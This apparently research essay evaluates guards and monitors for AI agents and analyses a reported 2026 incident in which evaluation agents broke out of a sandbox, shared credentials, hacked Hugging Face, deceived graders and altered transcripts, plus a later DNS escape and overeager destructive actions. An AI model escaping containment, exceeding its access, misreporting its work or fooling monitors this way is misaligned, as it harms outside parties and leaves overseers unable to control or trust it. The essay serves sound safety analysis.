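The live test does show that false alarms reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The version of StepGuard trained with standard reinforcement learning raised more false alarms on safe actions, and the agent using it completed 85.3% of AgentDojo tasks and 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks. With the balanced version, the agent completed 90.7% and 66.7%. The attack success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points in each environment. The balanced version would be the better choice for most companies, except those that a single successful attack could ruin.

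A large general model isn't necessarily a better guard. On AgentDojo records from ToolSafe, GPT-4o flagged every unsafe call, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it flagged about 62% of the safe ones too. TS-Guard flagged 89% of the unsafe calls and about 7% of the safe ones.

StepGuard's 268 misses were more varied. In one, a user told the agent to find some code and submit it as coursework under the name Simon Thompson. StepGuard checked for leaked data, planted instructions and damaged systems, found none, and passed it. The evidence was in the request, so reading more of the agent's reasoning wouldn't obviously have helped.

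### Turning policies into rules

In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) instead built a guard around written policies. (ShieldAgent-THU is a separate model.) A language model extracts rules from documents such as the handbook of the software company GitLab. One rule forbids the agent from deleting confidential data if the user isn't authorised. The guard groups the rules by action, so when the agent proposes a deletion, the guard checks only the rules about deletion. It uses searches, classifiers and code to establish whether each condition holds.

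Some extracted rules are wrong or unimportant, so each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$ learned from examples. The guard compares two situations, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't, and gives each a probability

$$P \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}} \theta_r\Big)$$

The guard allows the action if the probability with it minus the probability without it is at least a threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose the invoice agent has one rule, with weight 2, against paying an unconfirmed new account. Paying breaks the rule and scores $e^0 = 1$, while not paying scores $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, which is below a threshold of $\epsilon = -0.1$, so the guard blocks the payment. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the guard would allow the payment.

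In the live test, an agent worked in six web environments and the guard gave it feedback at each step. Without a guard, the agent followed the policies in 45% of the tasks it completed, averaged over the environments. This rose to 48% when GPT-4o simply received the policies and judged the agent's actions, and to 64% with ShieldAgent. The largest gain was on GitLab, from 22.8% to 50.7%. Averaged over the environments, the agent still broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks it completed with ShieldAgent.

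These percentages cover only the tasks that the agent completed, and a guard can change which tasks those are. Suppose an agent completes 80 tasks and follows the policies in 40 of them, a rate of 50%. A crude guard that stopped half of the compliant tasks and three-quarters of the others would leave 20 compliant tasks and 10 others. The rate would rise to 67%, even though the agent completed half as many compliant tasks. Chen and colleagues' gains probably didn't arise this way, because ShieldAgent's false-alarm rate on stored records was only 4.8%, but the compliance figures alone can't rule it out.

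### Gates that replace a person

In Claude Code and Codex, an automated check makes a decision that a person used to make. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code normally asks for approval before every file write and command, and that some developers turn these approval requests off completely. The automated check should therefore be compared both with a person approving each action and with no check at all.

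Anthropic's incident log includes cases in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to agents that were too eager to help, not to attackers.

Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from auto mode's classifier so that the reasoning can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results so that instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A company can list its internal domains, code repositories and storage areas for the classifier. According to gu-log (2026), more than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review, and exceptions allow routine steps such as installing software that a project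 already lists.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, as well as the 52 real overeager actions. The quick stage missed 1.8% of the synthetic attempts and the full system missed 5.7%, according to gu-log. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses this exposed, the miss rate on attacks that weren't used to develop the fixes fell from 12% to 7%.

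A false-alarm rate of 0.4% applies to every call, so if errors were independent, an agent that made 100 harmless calls would have a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal. With the quick stage alone, which has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, at least one wrong refusal would be almost certain. The agent can usually try another approach, so one refusal tends to delay the task rather than end it.

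Hyrax reports a direct comparison in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts. If so, asking people to review a plan may be more useful than asking them to approve many single commands.

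Auto mode also changes how much unsupervised work an agent does. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. More unsupervised work could mean more dangerous attempts, and a lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm overall. In the test, 910 dangerous commands got past the people and 116 got past the classifier. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before more of them got through than with manual approval. ​

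Auto mode is therefore unlikely to increase harm for developers who were already approving prompts without reading them, though it might for the few who read every one.

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of OpenAI's auto-review in Codex, the reviewer approved 713 requests and refused seven, which suggests that it seldom hinders the agent. These counts don't show how many of the approved requests were harmful or whether the refusals were right.

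Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with 720 attempts on each product. No attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, and 42 (5.83%) succeeded against Codex with auto-review. If each scenario ran ten times, the attempts weren't independent, and zero successes across 72 scenarios is still compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios succeeding. The two products also use different models, which may differ in how well they resist injections without a gate, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the gates alone.

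### Did reading the reasoning help?

| Check | Compared with | Reads the agent's reasoning? | Does a comparison isolate that? | Harm measured | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StepGuard* | No guard | Yes, in at least some tests | No | Successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2% (AgentDojo) and from 21.2% to 9.3% (AgentDyn) | Up 1.0 point (AgentDojo), down 6.6 (AgentDyn), down 18.1 (AgentHarm) |
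| TS-Guard with feedback, GPT-4o agent | No guard | Yes | No | Successful attacks fell from 56.2% to 1.2% (AgentDojo) | Up 15.9 points |
| ShieldAgent | No guard | Its formal input is actions and observations | No | Policy compliance rose from 45% to 64% of completed tasks | Compliance figures exclude unfinished tasks |
| Codex auto-review | Human approval | OpenAI lists reasoning monitoring as a separate method | No | 5.83% of injection attempts succeeded, with no matching figure for human approval | Seven of 720 reviewed requests refused |
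| Claude Code auto mode | Human approval | No | Partly | 11% of dangerous commands got through, against 86% with human testers | 0.4% of calls wrongly blocked |

The results for StepGuard, TS-Guard, ShieldAgent and auto mode all support checking an agent's actions before they run, but none shows that reading the agent's reasoning reduced harm. StepGuard and TS-Guard had access to some reasoning, but neither was tested without it, so their success may come entirely from the request, the history and the tool call.

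Anthropic came closest to testing this question. Its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. Because Anthropic added both at once, the agent's messages may not have caused the decline.

These tests may also be poorly suited to showing a benefit from checking reasoning. In one of Mou and colleagues' records, a user asks for advice on improving communication and relationships. A tool result contains a planted request to manage a patient's psychological data, and the agent calls a tool named DestructiveMaintenance. The agent writes in its "Thought" that the task "now involves managing the psychological data of a specific patient", which is a clue. But a guard that knew only the user's request and the tool the agent was about to call would also have had ample reason for suspicion.

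## What do the 2026 incidents show about which check would have helped?

Researchers staged the attacks in those tests, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a real one against Hugging Face. OpenAI has since made several claims about which safeguards would have prevented it or raised the alarm in time. Some of these claims have better support than others, and none shows how much reading the agents' reasoning would have helped on its own. OpenAI also had warnings weeks before the breach, at least two of them from ordinary monitoring of its computer systems.

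### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also says the agents ran without the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products, and without auto-review, the action gate in Codex. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had monitors that looked for misconduct in agents' reasoning and actions but wasn't running them on these evaluations. The remaining safeguards were a sandbox, limits on network access, and conventional security tools.

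The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for the answers elsewhere. They could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, and they found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. They also used it as a message board to share methods and passwords. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

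OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion at the time. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face caught it through its own monitoring and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. An alert went off on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected the attack to its agents. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the attacking agents no longer existed by then. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' evaluations without realising what the agents were doing.

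### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's report lists three earlier occasions on which its staff found evidence of what the agents were doing.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using Artifactory for both purposes in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
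| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known flaws and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. They had a new message board running that afternoon.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so stopping the evaluation then and not restarting it would probably have prevented the attack. The tool flagged the behaviour, but $s$ in the earlier formula, the share of flagged harm that the flag prevents, was close to zero.

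The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so an agent scanning a network may have looked like it was doing its job. The reasoning traces could have helped here, because they might have shown that the agents were hunting for answers instead of solving the tasks. But by 5 July the responders knew that agents had administrator control of a server, and the evaluations still resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response hadn't understood the significance of the message board, and more evidence wouldn't necessarily have reached them either.

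### Would the production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that three safeguards it uses in its products would have made a difference.

OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk work in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is plausible because the work was hacking, but a classifier that judges content would presumably flag an agent whether it was attacking its assigned target or Hugging Face. Hugging Face had this problem when its security team asked Claude models to analyse the attack logs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained live attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Turning on the classifiers might have prevented the breach, but it would also have prevented the evaluation. OpenAI's claim is therefore poor evidence that a filter could have separated the permitted hacking from the forbidden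 kind.

The production system prompt and harness change how the agent behaves, so they are not checks. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could cut that rate to less than 1% of its former level. The report attributes the drop to Codex's setup in one passage and to ChatGPT's in another. OpenAI doesn't give the original rate, so we can't tell how many attacks would remain. If 20% of runs had attacked outside infrastructure before, a hundredfold drop would leave two in every 1,000. That would be a big improvement, but even one such run can matter, because on 10 July a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others to use.

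Still, if the figure holds up, a system prompt is probably the most efficient safeguard in the report, because it takes almost no effort to add and prevents attempts that a monitor would otherwise have to catch.

The claim about auto-review is the most relevant to decision-time checks. Again in preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the reviewer over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged "most of the dangerous actions in each tested rollout" (a rollout is one complete agent run). The report doesn't include how many rollouts OpenAI tested, how it chose them, or how many harmless actions the reviewer flagged.

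A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions can reliably alert people to a persistent agent, but it can't reliably stop one. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent. If an agent makes ten attempts, the reviewer has only an 11% chance of blocking them all, but it will almost certainly flag at least one. These agents were unusually persistent, so the reviewer would have needed a rule that stops the run or brings in a person after a few refusals. Auto-review also examines only actions that need elevated permissions. Agents had permission to fetch packages from Artifactory, so the reviewer would have had to treat a disguised request for an outside website differently from an ordinary download.

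A gate of this kind could at least separate the two sorts of hacking by comparing an action's target with the assigned target. If OpenAI's finding is confirmed by a fuller test, it will be evidence for action gates but won't show that anyone needed to read the reasoning.

### The monitors OpenAI built afterwards

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and described the new system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The system has four layers, which use more computation as a case becomes more suspicious.

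| Layer | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flags anything that might be a concern, at the price of some false alarms |
| 1: reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulation of evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the evaluation | Reconstructs events, and can run code in isolation to examine evidence |
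| 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs, system records and past incidents | Decides whether to alert a person |

Which layers apply depends on the work, according to NDTV Profit. Training runs for the most advanced models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI wants to run these checks at least every 30 minutes. In the second layer, security investigators look for events that need someone to step in, while separate alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. Only sensitive work gets the final layer. Where paging is on, urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

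In most of this system, the agent keeps acting while the monitors read, so those parts aren't decision-time checks. But an attack that takes days leaves time to step in.

### Thirty hours before the breach

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour through it. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had said that its reasoning monitors would have given "more than a day" of warning.

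These figures are hard to match to OpenAI's own timeline. The agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt server at 00:06 on 8 July, and first got confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the first event would have come 76 hours before the second, so "more than 30 hours" would greatly understate the gap. The figure fits better if OpenAI dates the escape from the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then got onto the internet.

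The choice of starting point affects what the monitors would have prevented. By 22:38 on 9 July, thirty hours before the breach, agents had already run code inside another company's application on the cloud service Modal and used leaked credentials to upload files to another outside service. An alert at that hour could have protected Hugging Face but not the other two services. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes the warning would have let responders interrupt the agents before they accessed external services, but that would be true only if the alert came earlier.

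A bigger problem is that OpenAI designed the expanded system after studying this attack. It says that in a separate review of old training records, it got better at finding this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". The live monitors may have had the same advantage, in which case the replay tested them on an attack they had been tuned to catch. OpenAI could reduce this doubt fairly easily by replaying the attack through the monitor it was already using before July to check the reasoning of its internal coding agents. Nobody had adjusted that monitor to catch this attack. OpenAI also tests the new system with simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it, and these can include behaviour unlike July's. For now the replay is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

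The replay is also an incomplete test without a false-alarm rate. OpenAI's August report gives none for any of its claims, and neither do the accounts of the October system in NDTV Profit and Business Today. A monitor that paged staff whenever an agent probed its environment would have passed the replay easily, but it might also have paged them constantly, because OpenAI found that such probing had become more common during the training of the model that led the attack.

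Finally, the baseline was weak because the replay compares the new monitors with a July arrangement in which no misalignment monitor was running. The replay also tests the whole system, including network logs, together with faster escalation to staff. So even if the 30-hour figure is right, we can't tell how many of those hours came from reading the reasoning.

### Would the network logs have been enough?

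Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, argued that reasoning monitors "would have provided only low-precision, redundant signals" compared with monitoring the infrastructure. He held this view even though he had expected the reasoning traces to contain a detailed record of the attack. OpenAI's account largely supports that expectation, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders.

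There is a good case that checks on the agents' reasoning would have been redundant. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool, and the one on 5 July followed a server crash. A simple network rule could have done even better. A package server has little reason to contact a public bug-tracking site, which is where the agents went at 00:06 on 8 July. A rule that flagged unusual destinations would have fired at once, ahead of the monitors in OpenAI's replay. A stricter rule would have fired on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

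But that network rule also has the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI's report records no alert from the company's existing security tools between 5 July and 19 July, while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Infrastructure monitoring could have caught the escape, but OpenAI's did not. A fair comparison between network rules and reasoning monitors would allow hindsight for both or for neither.

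A second signal can also help when people have dismissed the first. An alert for "port sweep activity" is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, but a reasoning trace in which the agent plans to take the answers from another company is harder to ignore. The trace may therefore be most useful to the person deciding how to respond to an alarm from another source.

The complaint about precision is harder to answer. Küsters argued in August, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that finding misconduct in one transcript afterwards is very different from raising a usable alarm across millions of them. This is the invoice company's base-rate problem on a much larger scale. Also, much of what a reasoning monitor would find is real but minor. OpenAI says most cheating by its models consists of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's history, which would hardly justify an urgent alert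 to the security team.

The number of agents involved makes this less of a problem than it seems, at least for an attack like July's. To raise the alarm, a monitor has to catch only one of them. Suppose 100 agents misbehave and a very strict monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each. If those chances are independent, it will flag at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

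OpenAI could therefore set a high threshold, accept many misses and still get an alarm. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since the agents shared a model and a message board and may have reasoned in similar ways. The argument also doesn't apply to a single agent that goes wrong by itself.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, defends reasoning monitors against a different critic, the physicist Barak Shoshany, who had argued that the incident showed containment and monitoring were "disproven". Henry replies that the incident didn't test monitoring, because OpenAI wasn't running it. That is a sound answer to Shoshany, but Potts could accept it and still prefer to spend the money on network alerts.

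Henry also raises a problem with relying on the agents' written record. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful spoofing, all of it minor. OpenAI says the tampering it observed with tool records did not affect the logs its monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. If agents can rewrite what a monitor reads, network logs held on separate machines become more valuable. OpenAI's final layer compares such logs with the agents' records.

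OpenAI has the records to settle most of this dispute. It could run three monitors over all its traffic from May to July: one with the full transcripts, one with the reasoning removed, and one with only the network and system logs. If all three were set to raise the same number of false alarms per week, comparing the times of their first correct alarms would show how much earlier, if at all, a monitor catches a problem when it can read the reasoning.

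### A detection in September

In September, after OpenAI had built the new monitors, a model in a training run exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

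This is much better evidence than the replay because nobody could have tuned the monitors on the September escape, which used a different route from July's. The monitors had to detect it in ordinary traffic when nobody knew there was anything to find. The test also included the people, who had been the weak point in June but this time stopped the work.

This is still only one case, and a monitor that catches just 5% of escapes would catch a single escape one time in twenty. OpenAI knows about this escape because the monitors flagged it, and it might have no record of one they missed. The published accounts also leave out how many false alarms staff had dealt with that month, and a team that gets several a day may not always respond in three minutes.

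The alert came after the model had reached the internet, so the monitors limited the escape but didn't prevent it. A correct DNS configuration would have prevented it without any monitor. We also don't know which evidence triggered the alert. The model may have written in its reasoning that it had found a way out, or the reviewer may have noticed the tool calls. The DNS queries would have left traces in the network logs, and an alert on those might have been just as fast.

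## How can an extra check create false confidence?

An extra check creates false confidence when people's belief in a system's safety rises by more than its safety does. Suppose the invoice company adds the reasoning check that misses most of the frauds the filter misses. The finance director expects it to stop 16 of the 20 frauds that get past the filter, but it stops only four.

The mistake does harm only if she acts on it, for example by cancelling a weekly audit that had been stopping another ten frauds. By her figures, at most 14 frauds will now succeed, down from 20. In fact up to 26 may succeed, which would leave the company worse off than before it bought the check, even though the check stops some fraud.

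### Checks that miss the same cases

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

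Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests.

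Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more should have failed together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared failures came from ordinary misconceptions. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. But a shared mistake didn't always produce shared failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program but made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times.

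How much a second program helped therefore depended heavily on which program it was. The table pairs Version 8, a program from Virginia that failed 323 times, with three programs from Irvine.

| Second program | Its own failures | Shared with version 8 | Shared if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 3.1 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 0.1 |

Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8 because it failed every time version 8 did. Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs, but it gave the right answer in 287 of the 323 cases that version 8 got wrong.

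Multiplying miss rates ignores all of this. Let $\theta_A$ be the chance that check $A$ misses a particular case and $\theta_B$ the chance that check $B$ does, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be their averages over all harmful cases. If the two checks err independently on each particular case, the share of cases that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

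The last term, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for one check also tend to be hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 for programs written in the same way, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to programs written by different methods. In the earlier example of crude and skilful frauds, each check missed 20%. Multiplying those rates gives 4% missed by both, but the covariance adds 12 percentage points, for a total of 16%.

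Language models seem to share errors as well. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

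The 60% comes mostly from exam questions, so it can't be used as the overlap between two fraud monitors, but buying the second monitor from another company still doesn't guarantee that the two will fail independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. A company could get five monitors just as cheaply, but five copies of one model with different instructions may miss nearly the same cases.

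A reasoning check can also fail in the same way as the agent, because the agent writes part of the evidence being checked. Diario TI reports figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. A monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, and about 1% when it could. The model's justification for the actions apparently led the monitor to accept them too, though this is only one incident.

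The company can test for shared failures by planting cases. Suppose it sends 200 invented frauds through both checks and each misses 40. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same eight or so. If both miss the same 30, the company should plan for 15% of such frauds getting through, not 4%. The planted frauds need to vary in difficulty, because easy ones alone would hide the overlap.

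One tempting shortcut makes the false confidence worse. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The company could try the same with fraud. If the two checks catch $a$ and $b$ frauds, and $k$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{k}$$

A company can estimate its total number of frauds from two checks by multiplying the number each caught and dividing by the number both caught. This method assumes that the checks are independent, which is what is in doubt. Suppose there are 100 frauds and each check catches 80, with 76 caught by both. The method gives an estimate of 84.2 frauds in total. Together the checks caught 84, so the company would conclude that it had missed almost none, when it had missed 16.

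Planted cases also have limits, because the agent may realise it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of tests of their behaviour. The company testing the agent can partly avoid this by planting the fraud in an otherwise ordinary invoice and leaving everything else as the agent usually finds it.

Independence is even harder to confirm when failures are very rare. If two checks each missed one harmful case in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same case about once in a million. Confirming that rate directly would take about three million harmful cases without a shared miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical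 software needs. They don't think subjective arguments are strong enough either.

### People who rely on the new check

Some early supporters of multi-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because the other versions would make up for its failures. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that hobbyist programmers could supply the versions by mail order. These supporters used the expected benefit of a second layer to justify putting less work into the first.

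Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined this kind of reaction in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, partly because any new guard might be the insider who helps the thieves. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one disloyal guard. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect a colleague to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

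Sagan's example of the last problem is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in January 1986. The joints in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, and some of the people involved accepted doubts about the first partly because there was a second. But the cold stiffened both seals, so the second offered little protection against the risk it had encouraged people to take.

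An extra safeguard can also cause an accident directly. In October 1966, a metal plate came loose in the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate as a safety measure. An AI monitor is also software with access to sensitive records, so it too can break or be attacked.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, can make people less attentive. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right, while others monitored the instruments without one. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

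The aid could still be worth having, because it announced most events. Let $c$ be the share of events that an aid announces, $r$ the rate at which people notice events by themselves, and $r'$ the rate at which they notice the events that the aid misses. If people respond to every announcement, the aid helps only when

$$c + (1-c)\,r' > r$$

With the figures from the simulation, $c$ must be above 93%. Suppose the invoice company's accountant would spot 90% of frauds working alone, and the reasoning check catches 80%. If the accountant then spots fewer than half of the frauds that the check misses, the two together catch fewer than the accountant would alone.

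Something similar may happen in mammography. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) deliberately chose a set of mammograms with many cancers that detection software had handled incorrectly. They gave 20 readers the set with the software's marks and 19 other readers the same set without them. The readers with the marks found fewer cancers overall, and the difference was largest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark. The software failed much more often on this set than it would in ordinary screening, so the study shows how readers respond to its failures but not how often those failures occur.

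Adding a second person may not reduce these errors. In later work, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made them about as often as individuals did. But people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The general claim that people take more risks when they feel protected is much more controversial. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers had responded by driving less carefully. A trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s gave the idea some support. Drivers whose taxis had anti-lock brakes braked harder and took corners more sharply than drivers without them, and had about as many accidents.

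The evidence against risk compensation is at least as strong. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that greater seat-belt use under American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers had become more reckless. In a 2019 review of 23 studies on bicycle helmets and risky behaviour, eighteen studies found no support for the theory, three were mixed, and two supported it. It would therefore be wrong to assume that riskier behaviour cancels out the benefit of every safeguard, and Peltzman's full offset looks like an exception, if it happened at all.

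James Hedlund's 2000 review of this literature argued that people are more likely to compensate for a protection when they notice it, when it affects them, when they have something to gain from taking more risk, and when they are free to change what they do. Most drivers hardly notice a car body that absorbs a crash better. A company that buys an AI monitor is more like the taxi drivers, because it knows it has the monitor and has a strong commercial reason to give the agent more freedom. Using extra safety to get more work done is rational, provided the company knows how much extra safety it has.

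To find out whether its accountants have become less careful, the company could randomly select some payments, tell the accountants that these have passed the reasoning check, and say nothing about the rest. It would plant the same kinds of fraud in both groups. If the accountants find 60% of the frauds in the payments they were told had passed and 90% in the others, being told is making them less careful. The company could also ask them each month how many frauds they think got through, then compare their guesses with the results of a random audit.

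People can think a tool has helped them when it has done the opposite. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards the programmers estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster, but tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools. The trial measured speed, not safety, and used tools from early 2025. But the programmers got much quicker feedback than accountants using a fraud monitor, who may never find out about a fraud that every check missed.

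### A check that has weakened or covers less than people think

A check can also lose value without anybody noticing. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces during training, but some of its graders, the models whose scores determine the reward, had access to those traces. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in 2026 that this had affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, though not GPT-5.5. A new automated scan of past training runs found the errors. Until then, anyone who relied on those models' traces was partly trusting a policy that OpenAI had unknowingly broken.

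OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability after accidentally grading chains of thought during RL, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that news of the accident would otherwise have caused.

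The remaining 20% is mostly about small effects. OpenAI had compared graders that could see the traces with graders that couldn't, and their scores agreed about as often as the scores of two trace-blind graders with slightly different instructions. Redwood Research points out that this comparison could have missed a 1% difference. If the error touched up to 1.5% of the training, and training used something like ten trillion tokens, then the amount of training in which the trace determined the reward could have been as much as

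$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ tokens}$$

That is a tiny share of the total, but it may still be more training than most published experiments used to study how quickly models learn to hide their reasoning. The ten trillion figure is the reviewer's guess, since OpenAI treats the real figure as commercially sensitive. OpenAI also ran experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had, and found no large changes in the properties it measured.

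The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or similarly worrying thoughts. Even then, their traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The greater loss would be early evidence of a problem with the models' goals, and people easily mistake a lack of such evidence for good news. The review also relies partly on trusting OpenAI. It describes the post as "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes the worst about what the company left out.

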